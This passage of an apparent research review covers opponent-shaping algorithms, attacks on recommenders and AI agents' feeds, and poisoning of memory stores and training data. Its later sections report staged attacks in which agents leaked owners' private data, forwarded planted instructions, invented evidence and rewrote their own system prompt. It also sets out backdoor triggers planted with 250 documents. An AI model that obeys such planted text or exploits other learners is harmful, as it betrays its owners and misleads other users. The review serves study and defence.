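M-FOS always scored above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Against the naive learner, it played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defection and a policy close to extortion. Extortion makes cooperating the learner's best response while giving the shaper the larger share.

A simple extortion policy shows how this is possible. The extorter defects if the learner has just defected, and cooperates with probability 5/7 if it has just cooperated. Each time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 but has a 5/7 chance of receiving 2 in the next round, for an average net gain of 3/7. The extorter gains 2 − 5/7 = 9/7 on average, three times as much. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages −1.57 and the extorter −0.71. The learner is exploited, but it still does better than the −2 it would get by always defecting.

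Extortion alone can't push a learner's score below −2, because the learner can always defect. The naive learner scored −2.14 because it changes its policy gradually, and M-FOS defected while the learner was still cooperating. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy and calculated the best response to it, M-FOS settled on something close to pure extortion and averaged −0.71.

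M-FOS had some advantages in these tests. It had no access to the opponent's learning rule, but it received the opponent's exact policy from the previous episode. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result for each opponent. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when trained with one of them, a genetic algorithm. With the other method, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA averaged −1.02.

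In the Coin Game, M-FOS saw only past play and scored 44.26 against a naive learner, which scored −24.62. Two naive learners playing each other scored 4.25 each, so M-FOS's shaping made its partner much worse off. The combined score of about 20 was also less than half of what two M-FOS agents achieved together. These scores don't support Schroeder de Witt's description of the shaping as guiding the partner towards socially optimal cooperation, although the naive learner did take more coins of its own colour.

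### Memory within and between episodes

M-FOS needs one network to play the game and another to choose how the first one plays. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplifies this to a single network, SHAPER, by separating two kinds of memory. Memory of the current episode lets an agent reward or punish a recent move, while memory of earlier episodes lets it see how the opponent's policy is changing. SHAPER stores both in the internal state that its recurrent network carries from one step to the next. This state persists through a series of opponent updates and resets only when a new series begins.

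Khan and colleagues compared the methods by playing them against naive learners in the Coin Game and in grid-world versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The Good Shepherd is an earlier method without this memory. Each cell gives the shaper's reward per episode, then its opponent's.

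| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |

In matching pennies, a shaper that can't adapt between the opponent's updates has to play at random, because the opponent would learn to exploit any pattern. The Good Shepherd is such a shaper, and it earned nothing. It earned the most in the Coin Game, which supports Khan and colleagues' argument that simple strategies are enough to shape an opponent in that game and that the game is a poor test.

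Opponents did much better in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. All three shapers raised their opponents' rewards as well as their own above those in the naive baselines, where agents earned only about 5.6 to 7.0 each. SHAPER harmed its opponent in one game and helped it in another, although it was trained to maximize its own reward in both.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, return to LOLA's approach of changing the agent's update, but without second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage at time t with

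$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

The sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently, and A²ₜ is the opponent's current advantage. The formula follows from assuming that the opponent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ²), where Q² is the return it expects from that action. Agent 1 can raise that expected return by treating the opponent well afterwards, so it should help the opponent after interactions that went well for agent 1 and hurt it after those that went badly.

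Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for the opponent, and βγ is 0.9. If agent 1's recent advantages sum to +1, cooperation gets a value of −1 + 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 0.8. If they sum to −1, the value is −2.8. Training makes cooperation more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this training produced a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's extra term can take a similar form under certain conditions.

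The method still needs the opponent's advantages during training, so it is better suited to a developer who controls both agents than to a firm facing a rival. In Duque and colleagues' experiments, the trained agents then played with fixed policies against a range of other agents. These matches test whether the trained agents cooperate and resist exploitation, but not whether they change what an opponent learns.

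### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the source of the naive language-model agents at the start of this report, adapts model-free shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each prompt gave the rules and payoffs, and the model replied with a single token, such as C or D. The naive agent's prompt also included both players' moves from the previous round. The shaper's prompt included those moves and a running count of each outcome, which replaced SHAPER's recurrent memory.

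Each training trial had five 20-round episodes, with five copies of the game running in parallel. The naive agent learned from its reward in each episode, and the shaper learned from its total reward over the whole trial. The researchers ran each shaping experiment with five random seeds and then had each trained pair play 100 games.

They used these payoffs, with the shaper's first:

| Game | Both choose the first action | Only the shaper chooses the second | Only the opponent chooses the second | Both choose the second |
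|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve, go straight) | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | −5, −5 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

In a fifth game, a cooperative variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The average payoffs per round after training were:

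| Game | Two naive agents | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative variant | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper got nearly the highest possible payoff in every game. In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag, which was better for both. In Chicken, naive pairs ended with one agent going straight and the other swerving, but which one swerved varied from run to run. The shaper made its opponent swerve.

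The results changed little with the opponent's starting policy. The researchers varied that policy by labeling the actions with different letters, since the model preferred some letters to others. Each cell below gives the shaper's average payoff, then the opponent's, grouped by the opponent's approximate starting probability of choosing the first action.

| Game | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
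| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.99, 0.01 | 3.95, 0.04 | 3.98, 0.07 |
| Matching pennies | 0.96, −0.96 | 0.99, −0.99 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 3.00, 1.00 | 2.99, 1.01 | 2.95, 1.05 |

Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When it presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53. When it listed the actions in reverse order, both agents started by choosing the same action about 99% of the time, and some runs never moved away from it. After the researchers added a bonus for exploration in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the shaper averaged 3.99 and 2.77 respectively. One of the five Chicken runs still ended with both agents swerving.

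The shaper also had more information than its opponent. To check whether this explained its success, the researchers gave one of two naive agents a count of outcomes within each episode. The count gave that agent no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the agent with the count averaged 2.60 against its opponent's 1.38, but when the researchers changed the opponent's letters, it scored 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. Its earlier lead had come from the starting policies, not the extra information.

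### How the opponents stayed exploited

A payoff of 3.96 in the prisoner's dilemma means that the shaper almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. The opponent could have earned 1 a round by defecting. It had presumably cooperated for so long that it hardly ever tried defecting, and so had little chance to learn that defecting gave a higher payoff. The runs that got stuck under the reversed prompt suggest that these models can stop exploring. If that is the explanation, a learner that kept exploring might escape the exploitation. The final games took place after training, so they don't show how long it would last against an opponent that kept learning.

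By the end of training, the shaper's behaviour would also have been the best choice against an opponent with a fixed policy, since defecting against a cooperator earns a reward of 4. Its behaviour earlier in training is better evidence of shaping. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time while the opponent continued to cooperate, and only later reduced it further, whereas a naive learner would have had no reason to wait.

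However, the shaper and the naive agents also differed in their training settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and the researchers tuned several of the shaper's settings separately for different games and opponents. The extra-information test used the naive settings for both agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the shaper's longer horizon. An agent with the shaper's settings but rewarded for one episode at a time would be a cleaner comparison.

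The matching pennies result depends on a weak opponent. Any agent can guarantee itself an average of 0 by choosing at random, and a no-regret learner would have lost almost nothing per round in a long game. This opponent lost 0.99 a round. The researchers had also cut its learning rate to a tenth of the usual value, so the shaper had the higher learning rate in this game. They made the cut because naive agents otherwise settled on fixed choices instead of mixing heads and tails.

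### Richer games and other opponents

Most of these experiments use two-player games with two actions, where the shaper can easily tell whether its opponent is cooperating. In a real market, a price cut might be retaliation, a clearance sale or a response to lower costs. Many other agents would also influence what the opponent learned, so the shaper would gain less from its efforts and find it harder to measure their effect.

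Most of the opponents were also gradient learners that treated the shaper as part of a fixed environment. They lacked the low swap regret that protects a learner from the timing tricks in the last section. Lu and colleagues' results against LOLA show that accounting for the opponent's learning isn't enough protection. But LOLA looks only one step ahead, and an opponent that planned as far ahead as the shaper would be a harder test.

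A shaper also needs practice. M-FOS trains against a series of opponents that each start learning from scratch, so it can try one approach, see how the opponent ends up behaving, and try another. A firm can't reset its competitor's algorithm, so it would need a good simulation of it or several similar competitors to learn from. ShapeLLM comes closer to a real encounter because its two agents learn together without being reset, but it still took 200 to 300 rounds of training.

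Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of behaviour in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. In one of their three games, each player privately learns how much it values some coins, sends the other a message in ordinary language and then proposes a split. Several open language models became greedy in all three games when they learned naively. Such agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning effort and found too cooperative.

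Piche and colleagues then trained language models with Advantage Alignment. They froze one of these agents and trained a naive agent against it. The naive agent failed to exploit the frozen one and learned to cooperate. The frozen agent no longer needed access to other agents' rewards, and it influenced the learner only through how it played. An agent can therefore shape another's learning after its own training has ended, as long as its policy already rewards cooperation and punishes greed.

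## Distorting what a recommender learns

A recommender system selects the songs, products or posts each person on a platform sees. Like the learners in the last section, it adjusts to how others behave. But it trains on data from everyone on the platform at once, and it uses one account's clicks, ratings and purchases to decide what other accounts see.

### How shared likes become recommendations

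Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a rating or a sign of interest, such as a click. Some methods find users with similar rows and recommend what those users liked, while others find items with similar columns. Matrix factorisation instead gives every user and item a short list of numbers and adjusts these until they reproduce the known ratings.

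Comparing columns is the easiest method to follow by hand. If n counts likes, the cosine similarity of items A and B is

$$\text{sim}(A,B)=\frac{n_{A\text{ and }B}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) describes a common version, which keeps each item's 50 nearest neighbours and scores a new item by adding up its similarities to everything the user has already chosen. The method only uses information about who liked a song, not what it sounds like.

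Suppose a popular item has 100 likes, a target item has 4, and one user likes both. Someone who wants to promote the target then opens twenty accounts.

| | Likes for popular item | Likes for target | Users who like both | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| New accounts like only the target | 100 | 24 | 1 | 0.02 |
| New accounts like both | 120 | 24 | 21 | 0.39 |

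Liking only the target makes it look less similar to the popular item, because most of the users who like the target then don't like the popular item. Liking both makes the two items look similar. Suppose a third item has 50 likes, 25 of them from users who also like the popular item. The added likes lower its similarity to the popular item from 0.35 to 0.32, so the target overtakes it, even though the third item's likes haven't changed.

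These accounts gain nothing directly from the likes, so the likes are worth giving only because the recommender learns from them. That makes them shaping by the test at the start of this report. The likes have less effect when the recommender has more data. If every number in the first row were 100 times larger, the same twenty accounts would raise the similarity only from 0.05 to 0.06.

### Promotion with few fake accounts

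A shilling attack uses fake profiles to promote or bury an item. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier research found that an attacker typically needs fake accounts equal to more than 1% of a platform's users, which means more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They tested whether 0.05% to 0.1% could be enough.

The method promotes the target indirectly. The attacker picks a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The fake accounts promote the trigger and also interact with the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two. The attacker doesn't need to know how the real recommender works, but does need some of the platform's data or similar data.

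Mao and colleagues tried this on four public datasets. The table gives results for a matrix-factorisation recommender with 0.1% fake accounts. The last three columns show the percentage of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the item.

| Dataset | Users | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.14 |
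| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens films | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 |

With half as many fake accounts, the indirect attack reached 0.38% of targeted users for books, 0.03% for arts and crafts and 0.83% for games.

These results improve greatly on the earlier attack, but the audiences are small. The percentages for books are all multiples of about 0.095, which suggests that they come from roughly 1,050 users. If so, ten fake accounts put the book in front of about twelve people. The MovieLens result at the lower rate is weaker still, because a single fake account raised the film's reach from 5.82% to 6.20%, which is less than the difference between the two runs without an attack (5.36% and 5.82%).

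The percentages also may not hold on a platform with a million users, where 0.05% is still 500 accounts. Mao and colleagues measured only the effect of the false data. A real attacker would also have to register the accounts and get past the platform's fraud detection, which a later section covers.

### Posts that climb an AI agent's feed

Some people now let a language-model agent run their social media accounts. The platform then learns from the agent's likes what to show it next. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied whether an attacker could use that feedback to take over an agent's feed.

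Their simulated platform turns the text of each post and each user's profile into a list of numbers, and compares these lists by cosine similarity. Post p gets the score

$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\left(1+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

where u is the user's profile and L holds the user's five most recent likes. Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted post only 0.68. Normally the ordinary post ranks higher. But if the agent has just liked five posts that closely resemble the planted one, the planted post might have an average similarity to them of 0.95, against 0.60 for the ordinary post. The planted post then scores 0.68 × 1.95 = 1.33, and the ordinary one 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

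The attacker plants several groups of posts. The first group closely fits the user's profile, and each later group fits it a little less. Likes for one group raise the scores of the next.

The drift has a limit. Let σ be a planted post's similarity to the profile, and σ* that of the last ordinary post to make the shortlist. At best, the planted post is almost identical to the recent likes, which doubles its score to 2σ. Under Xing and colleagues' assumptions, the ordinary post then scores σ*(1 + σ*σ). The planted post can therefore win only if

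$$\sigma\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^*}{2-\sigma^{*2}}$$

With σ* at 0.80, the lowest similarity that works is about 0.59.

Xing and colleagues ran 400 rounds for each of 50 user profiles. In each round, the platform shortlisted 100 posts and showed the agent ten of them at random. The attacker knew the user's profile and added 200 posts, in five groups, to 2,000 ordinary ones. The first column of figures shows how many rounds passed, on average, before the last group filled half the feed. The other columns show how often the agents liked planted posts, across five styles of writing, and ordinary ones.

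| Agent's model | Rounds | Planted posts liked | Ordinary posts liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 7–11% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 12–18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 9–14% | 12% |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | 188 | 12–13% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 7–8% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 20–30% | 16% |

The DeepSeek agent liked planted posts no more than ordinary ones, yet the last group took over its feed sooner than most other agents' feeds. An agent can therefore lose control of its feed even if it doesn't prefer planted posts.

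Part of the drift may come from the set-up, which removes posts from the pool once the agent has liked them, so less similar posts would rise over 400 rounds anyway. Even when the attacker planted only the last group, 40 of the 50 simulated users saw some of its posts. But the later groups appeared sooner when the researchers gave past likes more weight, which indicates that the feedback also contributed.

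In this experiment the feed was what learned, and the agents had no memory from one round to the next. The agents also had no memory in a further test with OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, where planted posts again took up a large share of the feed. Xing and colleagues measured no behaviour other than liking. They showed that an attacker can control what an agent reads, which matters more if the agent also remembers it, as the agents in the next section do.

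### People who train their own feeds

Ordinary users also act with the algorithm in mind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 657 participants and a music player they had built. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the main session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player actually chose every song at random.

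Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within five seconds. The second comparison is close to the test for shaping, because participants who didn't expect personal recommendations had nothing to gain from what the algorithm learned about them. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but each saw only one description of the study's purpose. Also, people told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, even though their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes.

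In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions and the results varied widely. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated so that they would hear more bands like the one playing it. Another clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

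The first participant was helping the recommender and the second was misleading it, but both made the platform's data hard to interpret. If likes rise after a company changes its algorithm, users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them.

### Coordinated fans and readers

Groups can influence what a recommender shows other people. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who each add the same new song to one of their existing playlists. The researchers trained a publicly released model from the streaming service Deezer on a million Spotify playlists, some of which contained the added song.

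The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the song's position matters. Small groups of fans did best by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. The training data has so few examples of what follows a rare song that a single addition can change the model's prediction. The table shows amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists that fans had edited.

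| Share of playlists edited | Song in a random position | Song after a rare one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 |

In the first row, about 200 fans got the song recommended for 0.46% of test playlists (0.02% × 22.8). Fans would have to know which songs are rare, but they could estimate this well from public streaming counts. The harm to others was small. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced one the listener would have wanted, and no artist lost much more than the rest.

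*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) shows that coordinated distortion can make some users better off and none worse off. In their model, a recommender with limited data keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while nine readers do the reverse. Each pattern's strength, its singular value, is the square root of the group's size, so the strengths are 10 and 3. If the recommender drops patterns weaker than 4, it loses the niche pattern and shows all 109 readers the popular book.

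If 40 of the 100 rate the niche book 0.6 instead of 0, the weaker pattern rises to about 4.06, the recommender keeps it, and every reader gets the book they prefer. A rating of 0.5 would raise the pattern to only 3.79, too low for the recommender to keep it, and with a rating above 1 the 40 would get the niche book themselves. Total ratings rise from 109 to 133, so the platform also gains if it earns money from engagement. The model leaves out the time people spend interacting with things they don't want.

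Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a book-review site. A language model had to pick two books out of four for each reader. Without the campaign, it picked niche books for only 7% to 58% of the readers who had chosen them, depending on the author. With the campaign, it did so for 90% to 100%, and overall accuracy barely changed. But the campaign involved 80% of the readers of popular books, far more than a real movement could expect. The test also included only 10 to 26 readers who had chosen each author's niche books.

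### Is some of this distortion legitimate?

The case for these campaigns starts with the undistorted data, which already favors some artists over others. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's tests, the model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists. A new musician may never get enough exposure for the recommender to learn who would like the music. Fans who add a song to their own playlists are real people expressing a real preference, and they make only very small changes. Someone who clicks "like" on a mediocre song to hear more of its genre is also giving the recommender useful information about their tastes.

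But anyone can use the same techniques. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a person who controls many playlists could use their method for private gain, and that popular artists could use it to increase their lead. If every artist's fans used it, the best-organised groups would benefit most. The method also changes listeners' recommendations without their consent.

The most useful distinction is between items that have an audience the recommender is missing and items that don't. In the example, the 40 inflated ratings help only the nine readers who wanted the niche book. Some distortion is therefore defensible, but the standard is hard to apply because a platform that has only ratings can't easily tell a neglected audience from an invented one. Checking that the accounts are real doesn't settle it either, since genuine fans can push a song that few other people want to hear.

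### Creators and sellers who write for the ranking model

People who publish things can change the item itself. They have long written web pages to rank highly in search engines, and language models now make such rewriting easy. *RLRF* (2025) describes training language-model agents by reinforcement learning to win ranking competitions, using the ranker's own output as feedback. The agents learned what the ranker scored highly and how to adapt to competing authors, and their skill carried over to rankers they had not trained on. Their tactics are deliberate in the second sense given at the start of this report, because the agents learned them through training and no person had to write them.

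*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many authors doing this at once. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked competing pages, such as product descriptions or news articles. A statistical model then found the five measurable features, such as length or readability, that best separated the top 10% from the rest. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match the top pages on those features, and a third scored quality.

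At the start, pages that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better. The correlation between resemblance and quality weakened in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.068. For web pages, it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. To check whether rewriting alone caused the drop, the researchers repeated the experiment in three areas with randomly chosen features as targets. The correlation then changed by +0.001 for retail (compared with −0.047 when authors followed the ranking), +0.014 for debate (−0.065) and −0.036 for news (−0.104).

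The average quality of the pages hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. But a winning style, already a weak sign of quality, became an even weaker one.

The ranker in this simulation never learns, so the simulated authors are adapting to a fixed model, not shaping what it learns. They would be shaping it if a company retrained the ranker on their rewritten pages and they wrote with that in mind. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and their simulated authors consider only the current round.

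### Live platforms and AI agents

The researchers ran the attacks and campaigns in these experiments on stored data, simulated feeds or a released copy of a company's model, never on a live platform. Evidence from real platforms is mainly self-reported. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw no sign of their own tactics in the Spotify playlists, which date from 2010 to 2017.

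AI agents also play a limited part in this evidence. Scripts or optimisation procedures produced the fake profiles and edited playlists. Language models wrote the planted posts and rewrote the web pages, but their instructions specified the aim. The agents in *RLRF* come closest to discovering their own tactics, though their developers trained them specifically to rank highly. No agent in these studies worked out for itself that distorting a recommender would help it achieve some other goal.

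Li and colleagues have data from Moltbook, a live discussion site where only AI agents can post, although they didn't study manipulation. Over ten weeks in early 2026, 175,000 agents wrote 2.4 million posts there. The researchers tested nine ways of predicting which forums an agent would join next. Comparing forums by the agents they shared, as in the worked example above, was among the most accurate. A matrix-factorisation method that learned a taste profile for each agent did worse than recommending the most popular forums, and using the agents' descriptions of themselves didn't improve the predictions.

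If that pattern holds elsewhere, recommenders that serve AI agents will depend heavily on popularity and shared membership. Someone who runs many agents could distort both by having them all join the same forums.

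## Language-model agents that learn from shared text and memory

Many deployed language-model agents have the memory that the agents in *The Like Trap* lacked. They keep notes and consult shared documents, and developers eventually replace their models with ones trained on more recent text. Unlike the ShapeLLM agents, they usually keep the same weights while they work, so other agents' text has to influence them through their notes, the shared documents, or the training data for their replacement models.

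| Place | How another agent's text gets in | How long it lasts | Who else it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The agent reads a message, forum post or web page | Until the session ends or newer text displaces it | Agents that read what this one writes next |
| Memory or knowledge store | The agent saves what it read, or someone adds a document to a shared store | Until someone deletes it | Every agent that uses the same store |
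| Training data | A developer collects web pages or logs | Until further training weakens it or a new model replaces the old one | Everyone who uses a copy of the model |

A single claim can pass through all three. An agent might read a false claim on a forum, save it to its notes and repeat it on a public page that a developer later collects for training.

### Messages that spread between agents

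Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes staged attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of people. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, became active every few minutes, and could post on a forum, message each other and make payments. They had weeks of conversation history when the tests began.

In one test, the researchers messaged a single agent, asking it to disclose its owner's private data and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their usage limits.

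In another test, the researchers spread a false belief by getting one agent to post an invented accusation against another and nudging a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of them made up further evidence. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. Learners in the simulated stock market amplified false bids in a similar way.

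Asking other agents for confirmation doesn't help if the attacker controls them. The researchers used three accounts to tell agents about a fictitious audit, with each account naming the others as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied, although some refused to treat agreement as proof. Suppose an agent thinks the audit has a 10% chance of being real, and one honest confirmation would triple the odds. Three independent confirmations would raise the chance to 75%. If one person is behind all three accounts, they should count as at most one confirmation, which would raise it to 25%.

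These are case studies without success rates, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often. Microsoft Research also notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to planted instructions in an earlier marketplace test, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. Both the models and the settings differed, so the network may not explain the whole difference.

Useful lessons spread the same way. One agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

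An agent's ability to discount a bad source also depends on its model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with the company's Claude models. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

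### Text that stays in memory

During the false audit, one agent ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. The text could then influence the agent's later work, and the owner didn't know the instructions had changed.

A shared knowledge store exposes more agents to planted text. When a question comes in, software searches the store for the passages that best match it and copies them into the model's context. A planted document competes only with passages on its own topic, so a large store gives little protection. *PoisonedRAG*, an attack described in the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. If a system retrieved five passages, all five could be planted. However, the attacker must plant separate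 documents for each target question.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) examined agents that use write-ups of earlier cases to do security work. Each false write-up took a person 30 to 60 minutes to produce and could mislead every agent that retrieved it, across different users and sessions.

### How many documents it takes to change a model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the size of a training set protects it from tampering, since one person can contribute only a tiny share of the data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data. Each altered document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.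 The attack worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning more from each example. It probably also helps that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so extra clean data doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

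Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase is also very different from teaching it a false belief about the world, which would have to persist despite everything else the model reads on the subject.

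Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is closer to a belief. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the model's rate of preferring the favoured company. "After tuning" means after training the model to follow instructions.

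| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before tuning | After tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The larger model picked up more from small amounts of planted text but lost most of it in tuning. The planted text was formatted as conversations with labelled speakers, which a filter could easily spot. Without the labels, the effect on the larger model disappeared after tuning. Even that model is tiny by commercial standards, so the pattern may not hold for the models people use.

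Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely a comment planted on someone else's web page is to reach the training data. They inserted comments into stored copies of pages and ran them through a public set of filters:

$$P(\text{included})=0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the chance that the text-extraction software keeps the comment, and the chance that the page passes the filters. At that rate, placing 250 comments in the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. But these comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as much as the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in those documents would take more than 8,000 comments and attempts on about 6 million pages.

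### Networks that seed the web

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is the best-known attempt to plant text for models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their own data. The network's output had reached 6.3 million articles by 2025, according to *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

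Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids* objects that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts, used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and failed to distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own test of four chatbots with 13 prompts, only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had barely covered, so the paper attributes them to these "data voids" rather than to deliberate manipulation.

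The two explanations are compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles can fill a void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The narrow questions are therefore weak evidence against manipulation, but they suggest that most users will rarely see its effects.

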